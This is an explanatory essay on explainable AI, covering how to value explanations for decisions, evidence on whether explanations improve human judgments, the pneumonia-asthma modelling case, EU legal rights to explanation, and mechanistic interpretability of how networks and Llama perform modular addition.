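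Guo and colleagues reanalysed two earlier experiments with human participants. In one, by Lai and Tan, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Their accuracy was 10 percentage points higher with heatmaps of the words that mattered most to the model, 8 points higher with similar reviews, and 7 points higher with heatmaps that highlighted words at random. The confidence intervals for the real heatmaps (7 to 13 points) and the random ones (3 to 10) overlap. Random highlighting contains no information about whether a review is fake, so something other than the content of the explanations, perhaps more careful reading, may have produced much of the gain.

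In the other experiment, by Bansal and colleagues, participants judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive. Explanations changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. According to Guo and colleagues, almost none of the explanations contained information that participants' own decisions didn't already reflect, so the framework would have predicted the failure. This is plausible, but they did the calculation after the results were known. A real test would make such predictions before the experiment.

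Their final demonstration comes from mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain networks by their internal computation. They trained one language model on toxic comments and another on non-toxic ones. For each test text, they chose one of the two models at random to continue it, and an auditor had to decide which model they had chosen. The explanations came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a model's activations as a large set of internal features, only a few of which are active at once. The language model Qwen3-14B described each feature in words.

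For the ideal agent, the value of the explanation rose until the explanation included the three most important features, then levelled off about 4% short of the theoretic value. The auditor was also Qwen3-14B, standing in for a person. Seeing one or two features did not improve its accuracy, while seeing three, four and five improved it by 2, 3 and 4 percentage points respectively. The auditor therefore missed much of the information in the explanations, but we can't tell from this whether people would miss it too.

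The audit also doesn't fit Proposition 1 well. Activations depend on which model produced them, and the auditor wants to know which model that is. The activations might therefore give the auditor information that the text doesn't, just as the bank's explanation did for the applicant. If so, a benchmark that assumes the text contains everything in the explanation is too low.

### Do explanations improve people's decisions?

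In the meta-analysis *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found that explanations did not significantly improve decisions. They analysed 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers. An effect size here is the difference between two average results, measured in standard deviations. Guo and colleagues cite this meta-analysis but misleadingly describe it as covering "370 studies".

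People who had help from an AI did better than people alone by 0.62 standard deviations when the AI's output came with an explanation (142 effect sizes) and by 0.65 when it didn't (228). Compared with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, the combination did worse by 0.25 standard deviations with explanations and 0.21 without. However, the effect sizes with and without explanations mostly come from different experiments, with different tasks, systems and participants, so we can't infer from them the effect of adding an explanation to the same AI.

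To measure how much an explanation helps someone make a decision, we need to compare people who see a prediction and its explanation with people who see only the prediction. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled such comparisons for classification tasks, with 7,706 participants. Explanations improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If participants' accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, this would be about one more correct decision in a hundred.

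Even this estimate may be too high. The gain was 0.05 and not statistically significant in the studies with a low risk of bias, but 0.28 in those with a high risk. The type of explanation, whether an importance score, a counterfactual or a similar example, made no significant difference. When Haag compared people who had both a prediction and an explanation with people who had no help, the gain was 0.52, so most of the benefit probably came from the prediction.

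One reason for the weak results may be that participants rarely find out whether they were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 papers and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. With explanations but no feedback, the person and AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, they did 0.30 better, although the interval (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero.

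We would expect this if people have to learn how far to trust an explanation before they can use it. But the result with feedback is based on 24 effect sizes, and none of the experiments assigned feedback at random. Berger and colleagues also count 172 effect sizes with explanations, while the original table has 142.

Most of this evidence predates today's generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents collect 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on generative AI. In these studies, systems that gave explanations did bring larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002), so the older result may not carry over to newer systems. However, this was again a comparison between different experiments, and one of many made without correcting for the number of tests. Where researchers had also measured the AI alone, people working with AI still did worse than the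 better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations.

### Measuring what people learn

An alternative is to test people's knowledge directly. *How informative is your XAI?* (2025) proposes defining the "information power" of an explainable system by how much non-experts learn from it. In its example, participants run a simulated nuclear power plant without knowing the rules. They can ask an expert AI what it would do and why. If the AI advises adding water to the steam generator, it may explain that the water level is at or below 25. Afterwards, participants run the plant without help and take a test that includes what-if questions about situations they haven't met.

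The formula sorts the rules by the feature of the plant they concern, such as water level or temperature, and gives each feature j a weight γⱼ. The weights add up to 1. If a is the accuracy of the AI, the information power for one user is:

IP = a × Σⱼ γⱼ × (rules learned about j / all rules about j)

Suppose two features, water and pressure, have equal weights, and a user learns three of the four rules about water and one of the two about pressure. Her score is ½ × 0.75 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.625. If the AI is 80% accurate, multiplying by 0.8 lowers her score to 0.5. The system's overall score is the average of all users' scores.

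The proposal credits the system with everything participants learn, on the grounds that they knew nothing beforehand. But they can also learn by operating the plant and seeing what happens, so a comparison group without explanations is needed to isolate what the explanations taught. Multiplying by the AI's accuracy is also questionable, because two users who learn the same rules get different scores if one user's AI gives better advice. The method needs a task with fixed rules that the AI has mastered, which excludes much of medicine and lending. It is still only a design, as the paper has no results from users.

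The method mostly tests knowledge of the plant rather than of the decision tree that gives the advice. It therefore addresses the half of the original definition of informativeness that concerns the problem being solved.

### Understanding for tasks nobody has foreseen

Guo and colleagues side with researchers who want to connect explanations to practice "rather than pursuing understanding for its own sake". They point out that an explanation can be faithful to a model without helping anybody understand it. *Informational Substitutes* (2017), a theoretical paper on how pieces of information combine, argues more generally that information probably has no innate value, except to satisfy curiosity, and that its worth usually comes from the decisions people use it for. On this view, anyone who calls an explanation useful should be able to name a decision it improves.

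*How informative is your XAI?*, by contrast, treats task performance as an indirect measure of an explanation's quality. Results depend so heavily on the application that they are hard to compare, and "understanding" can mean anything from being able to do something to comprehending it deeply. Performance can also be misleading. Lipton's doctoral student could do well by following her adviser's recommendations without learning anything about where to send her next paper, and the random heatmaps improved accuracy though they contained no information about the reviews.

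I think the best argument for understanding is that people don't know which decisions they will face. The earlier explanation, which divided the high-risk patients into risks of 85% and 55%, was worth nothing when going without a biopsy was worth 0.5, so an evaluator who tested it only under those conditions would have discarded it. But if the hospital discovers that biopsies cause more complications than it thought, going without one might now be worth 0.6. With the prediction alone, the doctor then gets (0.7 + 0.6)/2 = 0.65. If she also has the explanation, she cancels the biopsies for patients at 55% and gets ¼ × 0.85 + ¼ × 0.6 + ½ × 0.6 = 0.6625.

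Guo and colleagues partly address uncertain utilities by comparing explanations at every possible threshold, meaning the risk at which the doctor switches from one action to the other. If one explanation is worth at least as much as another at every threshold, it is worth at least as much in any decision that depends on whether the patient has the disease. They also propose measuring the theoretic value in the worst case over all thresholds. This is less helpful because at a threshold of 5%, every patient in the example would have a biopsy no matter what the doctor learned, so the worst-case value is zero.

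Comparing thresholds also assumes that the doctor will only need to know who has the disease. The doctor may later need to know whether the model relies on marks left by a particular scanner, or whether it will work at another hospital. An evaluator can add these questions to the list of states, but only after somebody has thought of them. A refused applicant may also feel entitled to know the reason, regardless of what she plans to do next, and a test based on decisions doesn't count this.

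The two sides are closer than they seem, since *How informative is your XAI?* also accepts that understanding serves particular tasks and purposes. If the doctor thinks there is an even chance that the hospital will change its policy before her next decision, the difference between 85% and 55% is already worth 0.00625 to her. She can't calculate this value for decisions that nobody has imagined. For those, what-if questions about unfamiliar cases may be the best test available, though someone still has to choose the cases.

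## The problem the model solves and the problem the person faces

A doctor could predict a model's output for every new patient and still use the model for the wrong decision. In the mid-1990s, researchers compared several methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One method, which learns readable rules, produced a rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than patients in general.

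According to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, this was a real pattern in the data. Hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that patients with asthma often sought help sooner. But if hospitals had used the rule to decide whom to admit, they would have sent home some of the patients who most needed care.

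The model was built to predict deaths among patients who received the care that hospitals were already giving, but the doctor has to decide who should get that care.

### A correct answer to a different question

Among patients with the same data x, the share who die depends on which treatments t they received and how well each treatment worked:

p(death | x) = Σₜ p(t | x) × p(death | x, t)

The model learns only the total on the left. Suppose, using invented numbers, that every asthma patient goes to intensive care and 5% of them die. Doctors admit a random half of the other patients. Of these, 8% die, compared with 12% of those who stay at home, so the average is 10%. The model predicts 5% for asthma patients and 10% for everyone else, and both predictions are correct.

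To decide whether to admit a patient, a doctor needs to compare the patient's risk of dying in hospital with their risk at home. For patients without asthma, admission lowers the risk by 4 percentage points. If 30% of asthma patients would die at home, intensive care would lower their risk by 25 points, so they would benefit most from admission even though the model ranks them last. Nobody could work out the 30% from these records, because no asthma patient in them stayed at home.

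Suppose that in another country asthma really does protect people, and only 5% of asthma patients with pneumonia would die wherever doctors treated them. If hospitals there also send all of these patients to intensive care, their records look the same, so training on them produces the same model and the same explanations computed from it. A doctor could know every weight in the model and still not know which country she was in, although she should admit asthma patients in one and could safely send them home in the other. To tell the difference, she has to know that the model predicts death under the hospitals' existing treatment policy, and what that policy was.

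A hospital can use the model unchanged to forecast its pneumonia deaths next winter, as long as doctors keep treating patients as before. Once doctors start treating patients according to the model's ranking, its forecast for asthma patients becomes badly wrong.

### How far reading the model helps

Neural networks were the most accurate models in the 1990s study. On one data set, a network gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived 86% of the time, compared with 77% for logistic regression. The researchers still judged the networks too risky to use on patients. They knew how they might repair the asthma error, for example by removing asthma from the inputs, but they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. Logistic regression had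 learned the asthma pattern too, but the researchers could correct it by changing the weight on asthma from negative to zero or positive.

Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the data sets, which covers 14,199 patients, of whom about 11% died. They trained a model that adds up a separate curve for each of 46 inputs, plus terms for ten pairs of inputs. It was slightly more accurate than logistic regression or a random forest on these data, and people can inspect each curve as a graph. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that, as with asthma, patients with these conditions may get earlier and more aggressive care. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a talk on this work, adds that the old network had probably learned the chest pain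 pattern too, but nobody had noticed because the rule-learning method had not produced a rule about it.

Reading the structure therefore helped people discover something about the problem, but they had to contribute a lot of their own knowledge. The graph for chest pain shows a lower risk but doesn't show why. Doctors found it suspicious because they already knew that chest pain is bad for people.

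Other graphs are harder to judge. Predicted risk jumps at about age 67 and again at 86. Retirement might explain the first jump by changing people's health insurance or activity, and the second might occur because doctors treat patients over 85 differently. Caruana and colleagues say that such details could also come from overfitting, from correlations or interactions with other inputs, or from something nobody measured. They warn against reading the curves as causes, since some of them depend on which other inputs the model has, as the vaccination weight does in Lipton's example. For the same reason, removing asthma from the inputs may not be a safe repair, because a related input such as wheezing could take over part of its effect.

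In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, the legal scholars Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas explain why a rule can be readable and still unjustified. People can learn what a model does from a description of the rule, but to judge whether a decision should rest on it, they need to know why the rule is what it is. They usually fill this gap with intuition. For example, somebody investigated the asthma rule because it looked wrong. But developers value machine learning partly because it finds patterns nobody would have guessed, so people who rely on intuition may reject a sound rule or accept an unsound one. Selbst and Barocas conclude that people also need an account of how developers built the model, including the choices they made.

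### Three things a user may need to learn

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, separate three things that people may want to understand:

- The *task boundary*, f, gives the true answer for every case, such as whether an applicant would repay a loan.
- The *model's boundary*, g, gives the model's answer for every case. This is the decision function under another name.
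- The *model's errors*, z, are the cases where the two disagree: z(x) = 1 if f(x) ≠ g(x), and 0 otherwise.

Suppose that everyone with at least 100 points on the simple loan score would repay, and nobody else would. The bank's pass mark is 110, so it wrongly rejects applicants who score at least 100 but less than 110. An applicant with 105 points can use the formula to check the bank's arithmetic, but she can't learn from it that the bank is wrong about her.

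Chen and colleagues examined 32 papers that test explanations on people, and found that every quantitative measure of understanding concerned the task boundary, the model's boundary, or the model's errors. Which of these matters most depends on the person. Doctors and patients mostly care about the task boundary, while a loan applicant may want to know the model's boundary and especially its errors, so that she can appeal.

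If the user doesn't see the model's prediction, an explanation can help her guess it, and so teach her about the model's boundary. But once she does see the prediction, Chen and colleagues argue, an explanation derived from the model alone can't improve her knowledge of the task boundary or the errors unless she already knows something about the task. The argument runs as follows:

1. The explanation method uses only the case x and the model g. Once these are fixed, the explanation is the same whatever the true answer is.
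2. The prediction is assumed to be the best answer that anyone could extract from the model for this case, so the explanation can't contain a better one.
3. A user who knows nothing about the task has nothing to check the explanation against. She does best to follow the prediction, with or without an explanation.

One example from the literature is an alien who has to sort texts by topic but understands no human language. If an explanation of a model's classification highlights the word "basketball", the alien learns that the model connects this string of symbols with the sports category. The alien still doesn't know what sport is, or whether the model has put the text in the right category.

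The ideal agent in the biopsy example gains nothing from an explanation because it already knows how all the data relate to the disease, and the alien gains nothing because it knows too little. If explanations of a model improve decisions about the world, they do so for people whose knowledge falls between these two extremes.

The assumption in step 2 is strong. A network's activations may contain information that its output doesn't use, and an explanation that showed this information could in principle improve on the prediction. A confidence score alone does not. The alien could use it to doubt predictions made with only 55% confidence, but it would first have to know that such predictions are wrong more often, which requires comparing the model's outputs with true answers. Chen and colleagues recommend adding this kind of information to explanations. For example, if an explanation lists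 the word "Chicago" as a sign that a hotel review is fake, it could also give the model's accuracy in such cases.

People who know something about the task can use that knowledge to judge whether an input is *relevant*, as when they distrust a prediction of reoffending that relies on race. They can also judge the *mechanism*, meaning how the input affects the output. The doctors who rejected the asthma rule accepted asthma as an input but objected to the direction of its effect.

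Both judgments can be wrong. In one well-known data set, the word "Chicago" is a useful clue to whether a review is fake, even though it seems irrelevant. Paid writers wrote the fake reviews about Chicago hotels, and people who invent a stay tend to leave out details such as the street or neighbourhood. A user who overruled the model whenever it relied on "Chicago" might make worse decisions. She could learn something new about fake reviews from the explanation, but only if she can work out why the word matters.

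### What the experiment measured

Chen and colleagues asked 242 people to guess whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant saw eight profiles that listed an age and a level of education, along with an artificial model's prediction and a highlight on the input that supposedly mattered more. The profiles were either young people with a master's degree or people in their late forties whose education ended with middle school.

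Chen and colleagues replaced the labels "age" and "education" with "feature A" and "feature B" for 106 participants, so that these participants had little knowledge to draw on. They agreed with the model 71% of the time, compared with 54% for the 136 who saw the real labels. The researchers conclude that people without intuitions about a task rely more on the model.

This is plausible, but the design also contributes to the difference. Half of the eight predictions, such as a low income for a young person with a master's degree, contradicted what most people would guess. A participant with ordinary views about income who ignored the model would have agreed with it 50% of the time.

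Seventy of the participants with real labels said beforehand that education matters more than age and that both raise income. Their rate of agreement depended on the prediction and the highlight:

| Prediction | Highlighted input | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Matches their likely guess | Education | 91% |
| Matches their likely guess | Age | 84% |
| Contradicts their likely guess | Age | 25% |
| Contradicts their likely guess | Education | 22% |

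Only the top two rows isolate the effect of the explanation, because their predictions are the same. Highlighting age for a young graduate who the model predicts will earn a lot makes little sense to someone with these views, and agreement fell by 7 points (p = 0.017). The much larger drop in the lower rows could occur even if nobody looked at the highlights, as Chen and colleagues point out. In this experiment, people's knowledge affected how they responded to an explanation, but whether they liked the prediction mattered far more.

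The experiment measured agreement, not accuracy, so it can't show whether anyone made better decisions. Chen and colleagues also say the experiment doesn't directly test their theorems.

Later studies are consistent with their account. Haag's meta-analysis found that explanations have a small effect, as we would expect if the results depend mainly on what participants already know. Berger and colleagues' analysis found better results with feedback, which also fits, because correct answers contain the information about the task boundary and the errors that an explanation of the model lacks. A direct test would randomize the explanation and the feedback independently, and measure participants' knowledge of the task beforehand, as Chen and colleagues did.

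### What developers should disclose about the problem

To find out which facts about the problem a user needs, we can keep the model fixed, change one fact at a time, and see whether the right decision changes. The two countries with identical asthma records differ in a fact that changes the right decision. At least five kinds of fact can have this effect.

Users need to know what the model is supposed to predict (the target) and what label it was actually trained to predict. A label that only approximates the target is a proxy. Caruana and colleagues trained a second model, on 195,901 patients, to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. Hospitals with unusually high return rates face financial penalties, because a high rate suggests poor care. But some very old patients die at home and never return, so the label puts them in the same class as patients who recovered. Someone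 who took a low score to mean "likely to stay well" would be wrong about them. Similarly, a loan applicant with an irregular income would want to know how the label treats late repayments.

It also matters which people the data cover and how those people were treated. The pneumonia data cover only adults, and the hospitals had already decided how to treat each of them. A bank knows who repaid only among the people it lent to. If its loan officers used to refuse everyone under 25 who had no guarantor, all the borrowers under 25 in its records had guarantors. A model trained on those records without an input for guarantors may rate young people as safe borrowers, for much the same reason that asthma looked safe in the pneumonia data.

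The consequences of each kind of error determine where to put the pass mark. Suppose a bank earns $1,000 when a borrower repays and loses $4,000 when she defaults. If p is the probability that she repays, lending is profitable when 1,000p > 4,000(1 − p), so p must be above 80%. If a default costs $9,000, p must be above 90%. An applicant with an 85% chance of repaying gets the loan in the first case but not in the second, although the model and her data are the same. In medicine, too, errors in either direction can do harm. Caruana and colleagues note that hospitals are dangerous, particularly for patients with weak immune systems, so admitting everyone would not be safe.

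The conditions of use also matter, including what the inputs mean. In the pneumonia data, 91% of patients have a heart rate of 0, which the hospitals recorded when nobody had measured it or when they assumed it was normal. No patient has a recorded rate between 40 and 120. If another hospital fed the model a healthy rate of 75 from a monitor, it would be using a part of the curve for which the model had no data. The conditions also include the decision developers intended the model for and whether anyone reviews its output.

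Finally, developers should disclose the groups for which the model is known to fail, such as patients with asthma and probably those with chest pain. These groups differ from the regions on Günther and colleagues' explanation cards, which show an applicant where the model will keep giving the same answer, even though that answer can be wrong for everyone in the region.

A user can't calculate any of these facts from the weights, so she depends on developers to record them and on someone to check the record. Even a thorough record covers only the failures people have found. This is a good reason to want readable models as well, since Caruana and colleagues noticed the chest pain pattern only after they could see the curves.

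### What people can demand under European law today

When a decision rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, Article 15(1)(h) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the significance and likely consequences of the processing. The leading case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025), concerns the customer who could not get a €10 phone contract.

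The phone company refused her, but the rule can still apply to Dun & Bradstreet, the credit agency that calculated the score. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that the Court had held in an earlier case that a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it.

Dun & Bradstreet told the customer it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally, and sent her a score indicating very good credit. According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the profile actually used had rated her unable to afford €10 a month. The Court of Justice held that the agency must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. If the two results did differ, it must also explain the difference.

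An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted the agency to disclose much more: the data it had used, the formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The agency would also provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule over about a year, so that she could check all this. This disclosure would rule out many possible models. But the Court requires a concise and intelligible explanation, such as how much different data would have changed her result.

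This is a counterfactual explanation, and Günther and colleagues' results show that a single counterfactual may rule out very little. The expert's intervals could help her see how far the advice extends. An agency could describe them in plain language without disclosing the whole formula.

The judgment is less clear about whether she can also demand information about the problem. The Court said that the right covers "all relevant information" about the procedure and principles for using personal data, and that its main purpose is to let people express their views and contest the decision. People can't easily contest a score without knowing what event it predicts or for whom it tends to be wrong, so there is a good argument that the target and the known failures are relevant. But the Court didn't say so, and its examples concern how the customer's data affected the result.

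Companies can't refuse all explanation by pointing to trade secrets. They must submit the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The Court rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied access in such cases.

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* adds a right to an explanation that also covers decisions in which a human takes part. A person can ask whoever uses a high-risk system to explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit scoring, but not to critical infrastructure. For example, a bank would have to tell a loan applicant whether the score alone determined the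 outcome or a loan officer also weighed other evidence.

The Act's most detailed requirements about the problem are in Annex IV, which lists what a provider's technical documentation must contain. The list includes the system's intended purpose, what the system is designed to optimise for, where the training data came from and how people labelled them, and how accurate the system is for particular groups. This covers much of what the five kinds of disclosure require, although Annex IV doesn't expressly require providers to say how serious each kind of error is. But the documentation is for national authorities and the bodies that certify AI systems, and a refused applicant has no right to read it. Organisations that use a system receive instructions from its provider under Article 13. According to *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for such organisations, they need the information in these instructions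 to prepare the explanations they owe to individuals.

Most of these duties are not yet in force. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postpones the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 13 and the documentation duty. They will apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to its preamble, the amendment was needed because of delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national oversight. Smaller companies will be able to submit the Annex IV information on a simplified form.

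Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the amendment didn't postpone. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the Act's general starting date is still 2 August 2026, so on paper the right to an explanation already exists. But its practical effect is doubtful, because the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed. Under the amended Article 111, the Act also applies to operators of high-risk systems already on the market before the new date only if the design changes significantly from that date onwards. Read literally, this excludes every credit-scoring system now in use, at least until December 2027. Public authorities that use high-risk systems have until August 2030 to comply.

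The amendment does not change the GDPR right. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that legislators had separated the amendment from a wider package of digital reforms, and that the other reforms were not yet law. A person refused credit in the EU in December 2026 would therefore do best to rely on the GDPR and, for consumer loans, on the directive that began to apply on 20 November.

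## Describing the parts, the algorithm and the problem

A user can know exactly what a model predicts, and for whom it fails, without having any idea how it calculates its output. In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr divided the study of information-processing systems into three levels, which have room for both kinds of knowledge. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply them to neural networks:

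- The *computational level* covers what the system computes and why this is the right thing to compute.
- The *algorithmic level* covers how the system represents its inputs and outputs, and the steps that lead from one to the other.
- The *implementation level* covers the physical parts that carry out those steps. For a network, this means the multiplications with its weights and the hardware that performs them.

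*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes one of Marr's own examples, a cash register. The register adds up prices. Addition is the right operation because shoppers expect the same total whatever order the cashier scans the items in, and the rules of arithmetic guarantee this. This is an explanation at the computational level, and it holds whether the register uses gears or a chip.

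Suppose we train a small network to take the number of a month and how many months to add (from 1 to 12), and to output the number of the resulting month. For example, six months after August is 8 + 6 = 14, and since the calendar starts again after 12, the answer is 2, or February. At the computational level, the network adds *modulo* 12 (it keeps only the remainder after dividing by 12) because the months repeat. At the algorithmic level, it might count forward one month at a time, look up the answer in a memorised table of 144 sums, or treat the months as positions on a dial and turn the dial. At the implementation level, it multiplies activations by weights and adds up the results.

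All three algorithms give the same answers, so they have the same decision function. Someone who used Günther and colleagues' test to rule out every other function would know all 144 answers but not which algorithm the network uses.

### A complete explanation that explains little

We could explain why the network outputs 2 for August plus six months by writing down every multiplication, sum and activation between the input and the output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this trace the *straightforward explanation*. Every network has one for every input, and it amounts to a formal proof that the network gives that output. It is accurate and complete, but they say it is typically not a good explanation because it is neither concise nor illuminating.

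For a language model with 8 billion parameters, the trace contains roughly 8 billion multiplications for each word or part of a word the model processes. A person checking one per second would need about 250 years. She would then know that the output was correct for this input, but she would have to start again for another input, such as September plus six months.

If the trace lists every weight, it does about as well as possible on Günther and colleagues' measure, because it leaves only one possible decision function and so reduces the complexity to 0. But the measure assumes that the recipient can work out everything that follows from what she has learned. People can't, so an explanation also has to be short enough for them to use.

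Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore connect understanding with compression. Anyone who knows the rule "add the numbers, and subtract 12 if the result is more than 12" can reproduce the table of 144 sums. Shortness isn't enough, though. They point out that a zip file is shorter than the original document but no easier to understand.

### Looking for an adder in a microprocessor

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tests whether the standard methods of neuroscience can turn complete data about a system's parts into an understanding of the system. The test system is the MOS 6502, the processor used in the Apple I and, in an almost identical version, in an early Atari games console.

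Engineers already understand this chip. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding two numbers held in small stores called registers. The part that adds contains one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors, the chip's switches. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether the methods would lead them to a description like this.

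Jonas and Kording had far better data about the chip than neuroscientists have about any brain. Another team had photographed the chip and reconstructed the wiring of its 3,510 transistors, so Jonas and Kording could simulate each one while the chip started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall. The simulation produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second.

Neuroscientists often study what an animal can no longer do after losing part of its brain. Jonas and Kording did the same with the chip by disabling one transistor at a time and checking whether each of three games still drew its first frame. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, while about as many others made no difference. Another 186 were each necessary for only one game, which might suggest that the chip contains "Donkey Kong transistors".

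A processor's transistors perform simple functions, such as adding two bits, in whatever program needs them. Suppose a certain transistor helps to carry a 1 in some sums, and of three games tested, only Donkey Kong requires such a sum before its first frame. Disabling the transistor then stops only Donkey Kong, but this reveals little about what the transistor does, and a fourth game might need it too.

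The other analyses also found patterns. Some transistors switched on most often after the chip had drawn a pixel of a particular brightness. Neuroscientists use similar patterns to infer what a neuron detects, but the five transistors that Jonas and Kording show have no direct role in setting brightness. Average activity in regions of the chip had rhythms much like brain waves, but these were only a by-product of the computation. A method for detecting influence between regions correctly showed that the registers affect the accumulator, where the chip keeps the results of its arithmetic, but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. Jonas and Kording also reduced the whole chip's activity to six signals, some of which matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory.

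Some of these findings are true, but together they don't explain how the chip processes information. Lack of data can't have been the reason, because the wiring diagram was good enough to simulate the chip perfectly.

Jonas and Kording leave open the possibility that someone could work out how the chip functions from such data. A game mixes many operations, and they simulated only the start-up. If they had made the chip repeat a single addition, they would have learned much more by disabling transistors. They could also have searched for adders if they had suspected the chip contained any, and methods designed to find hierarchies might have succeeded without this hint. This seems right, but anyone who isolates one operation or searches for an adder relies on ideas about the problem and the algorithm that did not come from recordings of transistors.

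### One algorithm behind several circuits

Researchers who study modular addition can train a small network on that task alone, and number theory suggests which algorithms to look for. Despite these advantages, they at first seemed to find different algorithms in different networks.

In many of these networks, each number has a position on a circle, like an hour on a clock face. One circuit, the *clock*, adds the angles of the two numbers. On a twelve-hour face, 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°, which add up to 420°. That is one full turn plus 60°, the position of 2. Another circuit, the *pizza*, finds the point halfway between the two numbers. The midpoint of 8 and 6 lies in the direction of 7, which is half of 14. The midpoints of all pairs with the same answer lie on one line through the centre, so the network can get the answer from that line.

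Some networks contained both circuits. Others used many more circles. Networks trained on a related task, combining reorderings of a list, appeared to use yet another method. The networks seemed to have no common way of solving such problems.

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that all the circuits for modular addition follow one algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem lets us split a sum into smaller ones. For example, to add 8 and 6 modulo 12, we can first take the remainders after division by 3. These are 2 for 8 and 0 for 6, so the answer must have a remainder of 2, which leaves 2, 5, 8 and 11. After division by 4, the remainders are 0 and 2, so the answer must again have a remainder of 2, which leaves 2, 6 and 10. Only 2 is in both lists,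 so it is the answer.

The exact method works here because 12 is 3 × 4, and 3 and 4 have no common factor. But networks also learn to add modulo prime numbers, which can't be split this way. McCracken and colleagues found that in those cases the networks work with sets of numbers that lie close together on a circle, rather than sets with exactly the same remainder.

The sum of 8 and 9 modulo 13 is 4. We can arrange the numbers 0 to 12 around a circle in their usual order. On another circle, each number comes five places after the one before it, so 1 is in place 5, 2 is in place 10, and 3 is in place 15 − 13 = 2.

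| Circle | Place of 8 | Place of 9 | Sum of the places | Numbers within two places of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual order | 8 | 9 | 17 − 13 = 4 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| Steps of five | 1 | 6 | 7 | 1, 4, 7, 9, 12 |

Again, only the correct answer is in both lists.

Neurons in a real network respond most strongly at one point of a circle and more weakly further away, so we can model each circle as scoring every possible answer instead of making such a list. The score is the cosine of the answer's angle from the sum. On the circle with the usual order, 4 scores 1, but 3 and 5 both score 0.89, so a small error could lead to the wrong answer. When the network adds the scores from both circles, 4 scores 2 in total and no other number scores more than 0.69.

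McCracken and colleagues prove that if the neurons behave this way, a network needs only a few circles. According to their formula, five random circles for a modulus of 59, or nine for a modulus of 5,900, are enough to give a 90% chance that the correct answer beats every other by more than a tenth of its own score. When they trained clock networks, pizza networks and simpler networks on moduli of very different sizes, the number of circles did grow this slowly. But networks with a single hidden layer that don't learn their own representation of the inputs use every possible circle.

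### How Llama adds

*A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* (2026), by the AI interpretability company Goodfire, describes a similar method in Llama 3.1 8B, a large language model not trained specifically to add. It reports that a group of neurons in layer 18 does the addition.

Llama represents a number by its positions on several circles, each of which gives the remainder after division by a different number. For 6 + 8, the circle for 2 gives 0 + 0 = 0, so the answer is even. The circle for 5 gives 1 + 3 = 4, and the circle for 10 gives 6 + 8 = 14, which leaves a remainder of 4. The possible answers are 4, 14, 24 and so on, and a circle for 100 can pick out 14. Goodfire suspects that Llama needs the smaller circles because the large one is imprecise. The numbers 13 and 14 are almost in the same place on the circle for 100 but on opposite sides of the circle for 2.

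Llama uses the same neurons for days and months. To find the month six months after August, it converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. Someone who reasoned from the problem alone would have expected it to add modulo 12, and might have wasted time looking for a circle with twelve places. The computational level can suggest algorithms to look for, but it doesn't determine which one a network has learned.

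Goodfire tested its account by changing the sum on all the circles at once while Llama answered a question about months, and Llama's answer changed accordingly. Researchers often use such interventions to test whether a network runs a particular algorithm. But Goodfire enlarged the circles to many times their natural size, and it calls its account compelling but incomplete. The test also doesn't show whether a language model can correctly describe how it adds.

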